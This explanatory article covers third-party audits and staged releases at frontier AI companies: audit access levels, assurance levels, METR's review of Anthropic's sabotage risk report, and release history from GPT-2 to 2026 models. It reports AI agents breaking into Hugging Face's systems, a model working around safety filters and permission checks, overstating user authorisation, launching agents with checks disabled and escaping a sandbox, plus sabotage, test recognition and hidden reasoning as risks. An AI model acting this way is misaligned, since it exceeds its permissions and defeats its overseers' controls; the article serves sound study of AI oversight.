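# Third-party audits and slower release cycles at AI companies

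## Audits, staged releases and what would count as a constraint

Third-party audits and slower release cycles are two ways of holding AI companies to what they say about safety. In an audit, independent outsiders check a company's claims, systems and practices against a standard, using information that is not public. Under a slower release cycle, a company releases a new model to customers in stages or starts selling it later than it could. Both measures chiefly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and the few companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies compete hard for customers and investors, and they still mostly decide which auditors to admit and when to sell their models. It is an open question whether either measure changes what a company does when a lot of money is at stake.

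In the summer of 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Other developers, including Anthropic, had similar but milder incidents. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), used *We Must Pace the Frontier* to call on the industry to slow down and to promise outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. By mid-November, both companies had agreements with their first outside teams.

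### From training run to sale

Developers train a frontier model by running software that adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, using a huge body of data. During training, they save checkpoints, which are copies of the model at particular moments. Testers can run a checkpoint much as they would a finished model, so outsiders can examine a system before anyone can buy it. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that had surveyed AI companies on their safety practices, that outside assessors of its o3 model received early checkpoints as well as the final candidates for launch. A test result from an early checkpoint may not apply to the released model, because the developer goes on training the model and adding safeguards. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that even after release, a sound conclusion about an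 AI system may become misleading within days or weeks.

Before a company sells a model, its employees use it internally, often for the company's own research. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) calls this internal deployment. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), a model that speeds up AI research inside a company helps determine which models reach the public next, and how soon. Models used internally also commonly run with fewer safeguards and wider permissions. An outsider who tests only the products on sale learns little about any of this.

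When a company releases a model, it usually gives users access over the internet and in most cases keeps the parameters private. It also publishes a system card, which is its own account of the model's tests and safeguards. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that these cards can give little detail about how the company arrived at its results. Brundage and colleagues found that some cards do not name the outside evaluators whose work they mention.

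A system card reports on tests already done, while a frontier safety policy is a company's written statement, made in advance, of which model capabilities require which safeguards. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. OpenAI's policy, which the company writes and applies itself and can change, sets a "High" threshold in each area of risk it tracks. In biology, a model crosses that threshold if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, and OpenAI then commits not to deploy the model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At a higher "Critical" threshold, the policy also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to sell the model.

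### Kinds of check

Kumari reported in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (November 2026) that much safety testing still takes place inside the companies. The advantage is that staff can test a model throughout its training and correct it as they go. But they share the blind spots of the people who built it, and they work for a firm that wants to launch. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early so the company can meet a deadline.

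An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. The tester typically gives the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyses its responses. Either the developer or an outsider can run one, and calling every outside evaluation an audit causes a good deal of confusion. Suppose a company claims its model will not help a stranger break into a computer network. An evaluation can measure how often the model gave such help in a few hundred attempts. An auditor would want that figure, but would also ask whether the tested version is the one on sale, whether anyone monitors misuse after the launch, who approved the release and on what evidence, and whether the company left out any bad results.

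Brundage and colleagues define an audit as verifying whether specific claims are true and examining a company's systems and practices against a standard. By that definition, they wrote, no frontier AI company had been fully audited as of December 2025. They counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at the lowest of their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), a scale of how much confidence an audit can give. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes still narrower work, in which outsiders evaluate a model, review the company's test methods, or, as experts in a field such as biology, try the model on tasks of their own. This work covers models and how they are tested, but not how the company governs itself.

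What outside evaluators can find depends on their access to the model. With black-box access, they can send inputs and read outputs, as a customer does. With white-box access, they can also inspect the model's internals, including its parameters. Grey-box access lies between the two and may include the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had only black-box access. An embedded evaluator works inside the company, with access to its internal systems or staff. The term doesn't specify the task, which may be an audit of the whole firm or one narrow test.

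An outsider must also be independent to count as a third party. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than a hundred signatories, asks that frontier AI companies neither own nor govern the evaluating organisation, that the two have no other significant business together, and that no payment depend on the findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that evaluators should hold no equity in the company. The letter's terms allow evaluators to be paid. OpenAI offers payment to all its outside assessors and says it never depends on the result.

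Certification turns the result of a check into a mark that buyers can rely on without reading the report. Makers of consumer products, for example, pay organisations such as Underwriters Laboratories to test their goods because people avoid goods without the mark. This model fits AI badly because the product keeps changing after it is certified. Brundage and colleagues propose that any certificate should lapse, or at least be reviewed, when the facts behind it change.

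Governments also test models, mainly through the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). These bodies bring knowledge of national security that private auditors may lack. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with both as voluntary, so this kind of testing is not a licensing requirement.

### Staged release, late release and paused training

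The word "slowdown" covers several different decisions. In a staged release, the company gives a model to successively wider groups, perhaps a few selected firms, then subscribers, then everyone, and decides before each step whether to continue. Some customers therefore have the model from the first day. If the company delays the release instead, nobody outside gets the model until the company is ready. The reason may be safety testing, missing safeguards or a shortage of computers. In both cases the company can keep training its next model. A pause in training stops one training run or all of them, but doesn't affect products already on sale.

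Companies' own policies treat halting deployment and halting development as separate decisions. Of the twelve policies that METR compared, nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development, but only six did both. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions only for deployment, Magic and NVIDIA only for development, and Cohere had neither.

Public statements are less careful. Amodei used "pacing" to mean that capabilities should grow more slowly, so that companies have time to make their models safe and outside evaluators have time to confirm it. He wrote that this "does not mean halting model training". Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also builds frontier models, endorsed the call. Outlook India reported that he then said research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That would only delay releases, which is much less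 than Amodei had asked for.

A company that keeps a model from its customers loses sales, but it can still use the model to build the successor, so its technical lead may survive the delay or even grow. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors*, competition may lead companies to cut back external deployment to gain this kind of advantage. A late release is therefore weak evidence of sacrifice until we know what the company did with the model in the meantime.

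### Four grades of effect

Audits and delays can change a company's conduct a little or a lot. The results fall into four grades, which rise roughly with what they cost the company:

1. The company discloses more. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for what became METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).
2. The company fixes a fault. CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, and OpenAI cites the work as an example of outside testing that led to stronger safeguards.
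3. The company delays or limits a product. A developer whose model turns out to be very good at hacking may make it decline such tasks for the general public, to take a case that NPR describes.
4. The company gives up revenue or a lead. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, claims that Anthropic has done so "at many points" in order to keep to its mission.

This scale grades measures by how much the company gives up, which may not match how much they improve safety. A repaired flaw can prevent more harm than a month's delay. The scale is still useful because the doubt is about whether companies will give up launches and sales, and hardly anyone doubts that they will publish an extra appendix if asked. A delay gets the top grade only if the company lost business or position because of it. A pledge gets no grade until the company acts on it. Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like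 access", but Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that several researchers said the programme OpenAI announced in November fell well short of it.

### Would the company have done the same anyway?

Even an expensive step is weak evidence that audits or staged release constrain a company if the company would have taken it anyway. Each case below therefore needs both a grade and a judgement about whether the company would have taken the same step without them.

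Companies have many other reasons for caution. A faulty product drives away customers and invites lawsuits, ordinary engineering trouble delays launches, and a slowdown that binds everyone may hurt the leader least. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the field to slow down, and that it was preparing to sell shares to the public. This does not make Amodei insincere, but it means his request has more than one possible explanation. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz responds to the claim that Anthropic has given up revenue. He says the company sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost and sometimes does not, and that on other occasions it had less choice than outsiders might think.

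Observers disagree about why OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026, even though the event is well documented. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, wrote that no one was forcing the company to do anything. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* attributed the step to political pressure, and noted that California had just sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. ITPro's reading goes further than the OpenAI statement it quotes, which mentions only that the agreements support commitments under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary steps that six companies signed in September. The two accounts may both be right, because nobody ordered OpenAI to admit assessors, but it was facing a lawsuit, a scandal and a rival's public promise.

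Published documents can sometimes show whether an audit changed anything. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a section of an Anthropic risk report which concluded that the company's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR judged that the section's evidence did not adequately support this conclusion and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". It then published two reviews, one of the text it first received and one that accounted for the changes it expected Anthropic to make. Comparing them shows much of what the outside review altered. The review still ranks low as a constraint because METR agreed with the conclusion based on other evidence and the model was already on the market.

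OpenAI kept a similar record for gpt-oss, a model whose parameters it published. It had tried to estimate the worst that a malicious user could train the model to do, and outside reviewers recommended changes to the method. OpenAI listed the recommendations it adopted and explained why it rejected the others, though its own account is the only evidence that the review changed its method.

Comparisons between audited and unaudited companies can overstate or understate the effect of audits. As long as audits are voluntary, the more careful firms may be the ones that volunteer, and their existing caution is then mistaken for a result of the audit. Underestimates are harder to catch. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a company which expects an independent review may invest in better safeguards earlier in development. If so, the auditors will find little to correct, and the audit will appear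 to have had no effect even though the expectation of it led to better safeguards.

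## How an outside audit of an AI company is carried out

Audits of frontier AI companies do not yet follow a settled procedure. Brundage and colleagues proposed one in January 2026, drawing on financial auditing, aviation safety and computer security, but evaluators had tried only parts of it by then. *The Launch of AVERI* introduces the nonprofit that Brundage, the lead author, co-founded to make such audits effective and universal, so he has a stake in the idea. His paper is still a detailed guide to the steps, and a 2025 review by METR shows how several of them went in practice.

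### Scope and contract

The auditor and the company first agree on what the audit will cover. Brundage and colleagues want audits to address four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse of a model, behaviour its developer did not intend, theft of models and data or tampering with them, and harms from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. The auditor would assess each against the company's own policies, the law and industry best practice. Checking only the company's claims would not be enough, because a company can claim very little. If a developer truthfully stated that it thought about safety before a launch, an auditor who confirmed this would tell the public almost nothing.

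Companies usually ask outsiders for something narrower than an audit of the whole company. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of frontier AI developers, describes a two-stage risk assessment. The company's staff first measure a model's dangerous capabilities and then judge whether the safeguards contain them, and outsiders can help with either stage. Both stages concern the model and its safeguards, so an outsider may finish the work without learning who decides whether to launch the model or how they decide.

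A contract then sets what the auditors may examine, how they must store it, who settles disputes and what they may publish. At the end of 2025, companies still negotiated almost all these contracts one by one and kept them confidential. A company could therefore look for an evaluator who would accept easy terms. Standard terms would make this harder, and the AI Evaluator Forum has written a first set, called AEF-1. According to NPR, several evaluators have voluntarily adopted it and now answer a list of questions about their working conditions and conflicts of interest. Brundage, whose colleagues helped write AEF-1, calls it an early "bronze standard" and wants a more demanding one for full audits.

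Auditors can also put their questions, measures and pass criteria on record before they begin, so that nobody can change the criteria once the results are in.

### What each kind of access reveals

An evaluator with black-box access can show that a model does something dangerous, for example by getting it to write working attack code. It is much harder to show that a model cannot do something, because a failure may only mean that a filter blocked the answer, the evaluator phrased the request badly, or the model deliberately underperformed. Evaluators can remove some of this doubt if the company also gives them a version without the usual safeguards. Testing that version also shows what a malicious user could obtain if the safeguards failed.

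Grey-box access may let the evaluator see the model's chain of thought (its written-out reasoning) or the probabilities it gave to possible outputs. A model might write in its chain of thought that it is probably in a test, then give a harmless answer. A black-box tester would see only the answer.

White-box access lets researchers look for signs of hidden behaviour in the model's internal activity, without relying on what the model writes about itself. Companies are most reluctant to give this kind of access, because a thief who obtained the parameters could run the model without safeguards. Auditors can reduce the risk by working on the company's premises or on laptops that the company issues and monitors. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have also tested software from OpenMined, a nonprofit, that protects both the model and the evaluator's test material, although only on small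 systems that were not in commercial use.

Even complete access to a model leaves out much of what an auditor needs. Brundage and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box" access for training data, source code, internal documents, versions of the model without safeguards, and permission to train the model further. Auditors may have much of this without seeing the model's parameters. Even with the parameters, they may not know whether the company ignored its own staff's warnings before a launch.

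### Tests, documents and interviews

During testing, the evaluator has to get the model's best performance, because a weak attempt will make it look safer than it is. The evaluator must also try hard to break the safeguards, since ordinary use will hardly test them, and confirm that the tested version is the one the company sells. Brundage and colleagues ask companies to promise not to look at the test material or train models on it without the evaluator's consent. Evaluators can hide marked strings of text in the material, which may later show whether a company has broken that promise.

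The auditors also read risk assessments, incident reports, meeting minutes and records of who approved each release. They can rerun a sample of the company's own tests to check whether staff ran them as described and whether they reported only the flattering results. A release checklist can show whether the company followed its policy on a particular launch. Interviews help because people may not work the way the documents prescribe. If several employees mention that their team tends to cut corners, the auditors know to examine that team's work more closely.

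The hardest part of an audit is establishing whether the company has left something out. One method is compute accounting, in which the company records what its computers were used for and the auditors look for gaps. A large gap may mean poor bookkeeping or an undisclosed training run. The method is technically difficult, so auditors doing a modest audit will have to take the company's records on trust. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as the standards for financial auditors already allow.

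### Corrections, redaction and expiry

Before the auditors publish, the company reads a draft so that it can correct factual errors and supply evidence they missed. This also lets the company press for milder wording, so the auditors should record its objections and how they dealt with them. METR (2026) kept such a record in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It published one review of the text dated 11 February and another of the text dated 3 March, with an appendix on the differences. It also promised to publish an update if changes in Anthropic's public version affected its opinion.

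The audit report covers the scope, anything the auditors left out and why, their conclusions and reasoning, how confident readers can be in those conclusions, and what the company should fix. Brundage and colleagues want the board and senior executives, and in some cases a regulator, to receive the full text, and the public to receive a summary or redacted version. Redaction can protect trade secrets or keep dangerous instructions out of circulation, but it can also hide an embarrassing result. Readers of the public version cannot tell which has happened, so the auditors, who have seen both versions, should state whether the public one is fair and take any dispute to arbitration.

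Some audit findings go out of date faster than others. A company's management and safety culture change slowly, so auditors might examine them once or twice a year. A major training run, a release or a serious incident would call for a separate review. Filters and other settings can change daily, and only automated monitoring can keep up with them. Auditors should therefore state which model version and safety settings each finding applies to. But nobody has agreed how large a change must be before a finding no longer applies. The threshold has to be high enough that auditors can finish their work despite small updates, but low enough that a company can't keep citing an audit of a system it has since changed substantially.

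### Four levels of assurance

Audits can vary widely in depth, and a reader who sees only the word "audit" may trust a three-week test too much. Brundage and colleagues devised the AI Assurance Levels to prevent this. In the table, the dates under "Feasible yet?" are forecasts they made in January 2026.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | Errors it can largely rule out | Feasible yet? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
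| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of one system, plus chains of thought and a few internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents; basic failures of safeguards | Yes, with early pilots complete |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | Grey-box access to key systems with safeguards on or off; safety documents, decision records and staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas sampled | Early to mid-2026, if companies and auditors invest in methods and in protecting secrets |
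| AAL-3, high | Several years, with continuous monitoring | White-box access to all models; any process, decision or relevant employee | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs; material misstatements | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

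An auditor at AAL-1, the lowest level, might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor might add that the company followed its own release procedure for that launch. Neither auditor could rule out sustained deception, because at AAL-1 they largely believe what the company tells them, and at AAL-2 they still assume that the parts they sampled are typical of the rest. AAL-4 is meant for cases where there is no trust, such as an agreement between the United States and China in which each side expects the other to cheat.

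Brundage and colleagues estimate, with a great deal of uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. The boundaries between the levels are not very sharp. For example, their table counts chains of thought as black-box access at AAL-1, but their definitions count them as grey-box access.

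### How a true finding can mislead

An auditor can be right about everything they examined and still give a false impression of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four forms of it.

Portfolio blindness occurs when auditors examine a company's most visible system and assume its other systems are similar. For example, they might correctly find that the public chatbot is well controlled but never examine the internal version the company's engineers use, which has wider permissions and fewer safeguards. They would then know little about the company's most dangerous system.

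Configuration drift occurs when a system changes after the auditors have examined it. Even if the model itself stays the same, the company may give it a new tool, relax a filter or send some users' requests to a different model. People may then be able to misuse the system in ways that were impossible during the audit. The same problem arises if the auditors test a trial set-up that never matched the product on sale.

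A system may also be unsafe even if each of its parts is safe. For example, a model may reliably refuse to help with an attack when a user asks for it outright, but the user can split the attack into small, innocent-looking tasks and send them from several accounts. Each answer is harmless, but together they provide the help that the model would have refused. Academic researchers have shown that this works, and people have since done it outside the laboratory. Conversely, a model with alarming abilities may pose little actual risk if it has strong controls around it.

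The last form, boundary mismatch, concerns security. A company may protect its public service well with passwords, usage limits and monitoring, but poorly guard the computers that store the model's parameters. An auditor who tried to break in through the public service would report good security, but thieves who took the parameters could run the model without that service or its safeguards. At least two frontier AI companies have lost research secrets to theft.

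Auditors can avoid some of these errors by examining the whole company, including its hardware and management. This costs more and requires much deeper access, so the cheapest audits are the most likely to mislead in this way.

### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) illustrates several of these steps. Anthropic wrote the risk report as practice for obligations that its safety policy might later impose. It covered nine ways a model could commit sabotage, from doing deliberately poor work on safety research to copying itself out of the company's computers. Sabotage here means a model acting on its own, against its developer's intentions, in a way that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not fully negligible. The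 company was already selling both models, so the review could not have delayed their launch.

METR received an unredacted draft on 20 August 2025. Anthropic also provided an internal team's critique of the draft, sample data from earlier tests of the models' behaviour, and the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 fell below one of its capability thresholds. The reviewers could talk to Apollo Research, another evaluator, about its tests of an early version of Opus 4. They also used METR's earlier measurements of how long a task Claude models could complete.

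The reviewers then sent Anthropic a list of assumptions their judgement would depend on, and asked it to confirm or explain each one. Among other things, they wanted to know whether Anthropic had trained the model not to write down deceptive intentions in its chain of thought. Such training can hide these intentions without removing them. Anthropic first answered that the pressure on the model's reasoning had been negligible. When the reviewers asked for details, Anthropic investigated again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

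As another check on the company's answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal messaging system and let the reviewers contact them and other staff privately. The reviewers had completed only one of these interviews when the review was published on 28 October. They noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview is a weak test of the company's answers.

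METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low for both models, and it agreed with Anthropic's verdict on each of the nine routes. It also accepted that Opus 4 was unreliable on long and complex tasks. It had more reservations about two other claims, that the model could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks and that it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. The final review lists nine minor issues and three significant ones, none of which overturned the conclusion:

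- Opus 4 might pursue a bad goal almost by instinct, without ever writing about it in its chain of thought. Training pressure on its reasoning made this more plausible.
- The model might recognise a test without mentioning it, in which case its good behaviour in tests would prove less than Anthropic claimed.
- Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage, such as corrupting safety research or the training data of later models.

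An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and six significant issues. Anthropic corrected many of them before publication, but the reviewers also added some new ones, so the difference between the draft and final counts does not show exactly how many Anthropic corrected.

The reviewers could not check all of the evidence. They needed to know how much more capable Opus 4 might be than its predecessors, and one indication was the increase in effective compute, an estimate of training effort that accounts for better algorithms. Anthropic gave them its figures and later explained the method, but they could not directly verify the figures. They also considered testing the monitoring systems that Anthropic used to catch misbehaviour, but decided against it because their examples did not match the behaviour those systems were designed to detect. The public cannot repeat the check on the assumptions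 because METR could publish its questions but not Anthropic's answers.

Anthropic gave the reviewers both the full and redacted versions of its report so that they could judge the redactions, and asked them to comment publicly on what it had removed. The cuts were fairly small and concerned training methods, the filtering of training data, differences between generations of models and the state of internal research. METR found them justified on balance, but asked Anthropic to summarise some passages that were relevant to METR's conclusions. Anthropic also added a description of what it had shared. It read the review before publication because of a non-disclosure agreement, but made no changes.

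The review corrected a mistake that might otherwise have gone unnoticed. By the standards of Brundage and colleagues, three of whom worked at METR, it still meets only the lowest level of assurance. The reviewers relied on what Anthropic chose to tell them about its training, and they did not examine the company as a whole.

METR worked under much tighter limits in 2023, when it tested GPT-4 and Claude before their release. It later wrote that nobody should regard this work as an audit, and it described the tests as informal pilots and research collaborations. METR had signed non-disclosure agreements and had no right to publish its findings, and the companies had no formal obligation to consider its results when deciding whether to launch. For GPT-4, the testers saw several early versions but could not train them further, and they never had the final model. OpenAI acknowledged that the final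 model was better at solving problems and could handle longer texts, both of which mattered to the risk under study.

### The state of practice in December 2025

Most outside work at the end of 2025 looked more like those early tests than like the audit Brundage and colleagues have in mind. Evaluators mostly tested what models could do in areas such as biology, chemistry and hacking, and, increasingly, whether the models would deceive people. They seldom examined safeguards across a whole service, and hardly anyone looked at how the companies made decisions. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside assessment that explicitly addressed a frontier company's safety culture.

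The few evaluators with more than black-box access usually had it only briefly. Some could read chains of thought, but often only for a fixed set of examples, so they could not follow up a suspicious answer with another question. Companies often declined to guarantee that they would not train on the test material. Usage limits severely slowed the work, and software faults appeared after hours of testing. Companies also sometimes updated the model halfway through testing, or replaced it with a weaker version when their computers were overloaded. If nobody tells the evaluator about such a change, the results may combine data from two different models.

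Companies also varied widely in how much outside scrutiny they accepted. OpenAI and Anthropic had lasting relationships with private evaluators and government institutes. Google DeepMind said it used outsiders but often did not name them, while Meta, Mistral and xAI took part less consistently. Brundage and colleagues knew of no Chinese system that an independent evaluator had tested before release. They estimate that the specialised organisations had only a few hundred full-time staff in total, far too few to audit every frontier developer at the higher levels.

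Confidential contracts make this kind of survey difficult, and the authors relied on their own experience where they lacked published sources. Many of them work for organisations that evaluate AI systems or promote audits, so they know well the conditions evaluators work under, but they would also benefit if evaluators got wider access and demand for audits grew. Efforts to agree on common methods have continued since then, and in July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, issued guidance on best practice for third-party evaluators.

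### How far test results carry over to real use

A more basic objection is that even a well-run test may be a poor guide to what a model will do once people start using it. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR that results are very hard to apply outside the setting of the test. Anka Reuel, who researches evaluations at Stanford University, said the problem grows as evaluators move from single models to whole systems and then to groups of AI agents. Each step adds more ways for the results to vary. An agent that behaves well in a hundred trials may still misbehave when it encounters an unfamiliar tool or another agent.

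Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave better because of it. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has warned that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models in situations where the models believe nobody is watching. This undermines good results much more than bad ones, because dangerous behaviour in a test still shows what a model can do, while good behaviour may show only that the model recognised the test. A model may therefore be capable of worse behaviour than any that testers find.

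Tests are still useful despite these objections. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, considers them among the best evidence available about the safety of AI models. Mallen himself thinks they provide fairly strong evidence that current models which cheat at a task are not doing so to pursue a long-term goal. Brundage and colleagues accept that isolated tests are not enough to judge a whole company, so they add other kinds of evidence. Incident reports record what has already gone wrong in use. Documents and interviews can show whether employees ignored a warning, whether the test set-up matched the product and who would respond if the model misbehaved.

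By asking Anthropic about chains of thought, METR's reviewers learned something about how the company had trained its model that they could not have read off its test results, and it made them trust some of those results less. But they learned it because Anthropic rechecked its records and reported that its first answer might have been wrong. A company that wanted to mislead them could have left that answer unchanged. Even honest and complete records describe how people built and tested a model, so they cannot show what the model will do in a situation that none of those people foresaw.

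## How AI models are released in stages

Companies release models in stages partly so that problems testers didn't foresee come up while few people are exposed to them. OpenAI made the practice well known in 2019 with GPT-2, but companies now use the term "staged release" for a rather different procedure.

### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. It came in four sizes, from 124 million to about 1.5 billion parameters, but OpenAI published the parameters of only the smallest. It held back the rest because it feared that people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others in email or flood social media with abuse. In May it published the 355-million version and, according to MIT Technology Review, began calling its approach a "staged release". It published the 774-million version in August and the largest in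 November.

Larger models generally write more reliably. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI wanted to learn from the small versions before deciding about the large ones, and to give researchers and the public time to adapt. Some AI researchers thought the staged release was a smart precaution, while others called it a publicity stunt.

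OpenAI and four research partners used the nine months to study how people might misuse the model. Researchers at Cornell University showed people news articles written by GPT-2 and selected by a person. In one group, 72% of readers found them credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. The Cornell team later compared versions of different sizes. Readers gave the 355-million-parameter version a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The last increase was small, which OpenAI said made it more inclined to publish the full model.

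A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and got it to produce propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but the company had estimated in August that a usable detector would need to be right at least 99.9% of the time.

OpenAI also watched online forums for signs of misuse. It found some talk of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, mostly from people with little technical knowledge, but no working tools. Solaiman and colleagues admit that this monitoring would probably miss skilled groups, such as those working for governments. OpenAI therefore gathered hardly any evidence about the most dangerous users during the nine-month staged release.

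Meanwhile, other developers were catching up. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and students at Brown University had published a similar model, partly to show that they could. By November, larger language models were public. The delay was probably protecting very little by then, but OpenAI kept to its schedule because it wanted to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

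OpenAI had said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, might change its release plans, but it eventually published every size. OpenAI was giving GPT-2 away, so the case shows that a company will delay a model for nine months when no sales depend on it.

### From model sizes to groups of users

Customers now usually reach a model over the internet, which lets its developer record how they use it, tighten its filters, close accounts or withdraw the model. The developer can do none of this once people have downloaded the weights. Companies have therefore moved from releasing progressively larger versions of a model to giving progressively more people access to it. In 2019 the public got the weakest version first, whereas in 2026 the first customers for Anthropic's and Google's strongest models got them with fewer restrictions than the public did later.

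The stages have no standard length. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that thorough research on a system's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. It also describes a staged release that failed in 2022. Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but somebody leaked them after 12 days.

A full release sequence today has six steps. Companies may skip, combine or reorder steps, and most frontier models never reach the last one.

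| Step | What the company decides | What it can learn | What it can still reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Which staff may use the model, on which systems and with what permissions | How the model behaves on long, real tasks | It can stop the use, but can't undo a theft of the weights or damage to outside systems |
| Outside testers | Who tests, which versions they get and for how long | Dangerous abilities and weak safeguards that its staff missed | It can postpone the launch or end the testers' access |
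| Vetted customers | Which organisations to admit and which safeguards to relax for them | How well the model works on real systems in expert hands | It can close their accounts, but can't recall attack code the model has written |
| Paying users | Filters, usage limits and prices | Rare faults, unexpected uses and tricks for getting past the filters | It can tighten filters or withdraw the model, but can't undo harm already done |
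| Open programming access | Whether outside software may run the model automatically, and at what volume | How the model behaves inside tools that other companies built | It can cut customers off, but can't recall answers that rivals used to train their own models |
| Published weights | Whether to give up control of this version | What others build or break, if they report it | It can withhold the next version, but can't recall this one |

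Internal use can already reveal rare faults. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September, reports that monitoring of the company's own staff using the model found rare cases where it worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it started other agents with their permission checks switched off. This behaviour appeared in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, and Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish its task rather than pursue a goal of its own.

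Evidence about a model's behaviour builds up over time as staff use it. Anthropic considers its evidence on Mythos 5.1 somewhat weaker than its evidence on the earlier Mythos 5, because staff had used the new model less before the assessment. A company that shortens this period of internal use to launch sooner will know less about the model when it decides to sell it.

Outside testers bring different methods and expectations. METR had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten working days and concluded that the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. Another tester saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity. At this stage a company can still fix such a fault or delay the launch without disappointing customers, although it may already have planned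 the launch date.

### Vetted customers first

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but released it only to selected partners, including Amazon Web Services, through a programme named Project Glasswing. The company's reason was that the model was so good at finding security flaws that the software industry needed time to prepare (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Attackers can use such flaws to break in, so giving defenders the model first lets them repair some of the flaws before attackers have a comparable model.

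Anthropic also published a 244-page account of the model. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, it had never published one for a model it was not selling, and it announced no plans to release this one commercially. The partners faced looser controls than the public later would. Filters monitored their use for signs of abuse but did not block requests, according to *Project Glasswing*, a third party's summary of Anthropic's document.

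Defenders had a nine-week head start over the general public. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards, to everyone. It also released Mythos 5, an upgrade to Mythos Preview, to a small group of defenders. Nine weeks is enough time to repair many flaws, but a repair protects people only once it is installed, and hospitals or power companies may take much longer to do that.

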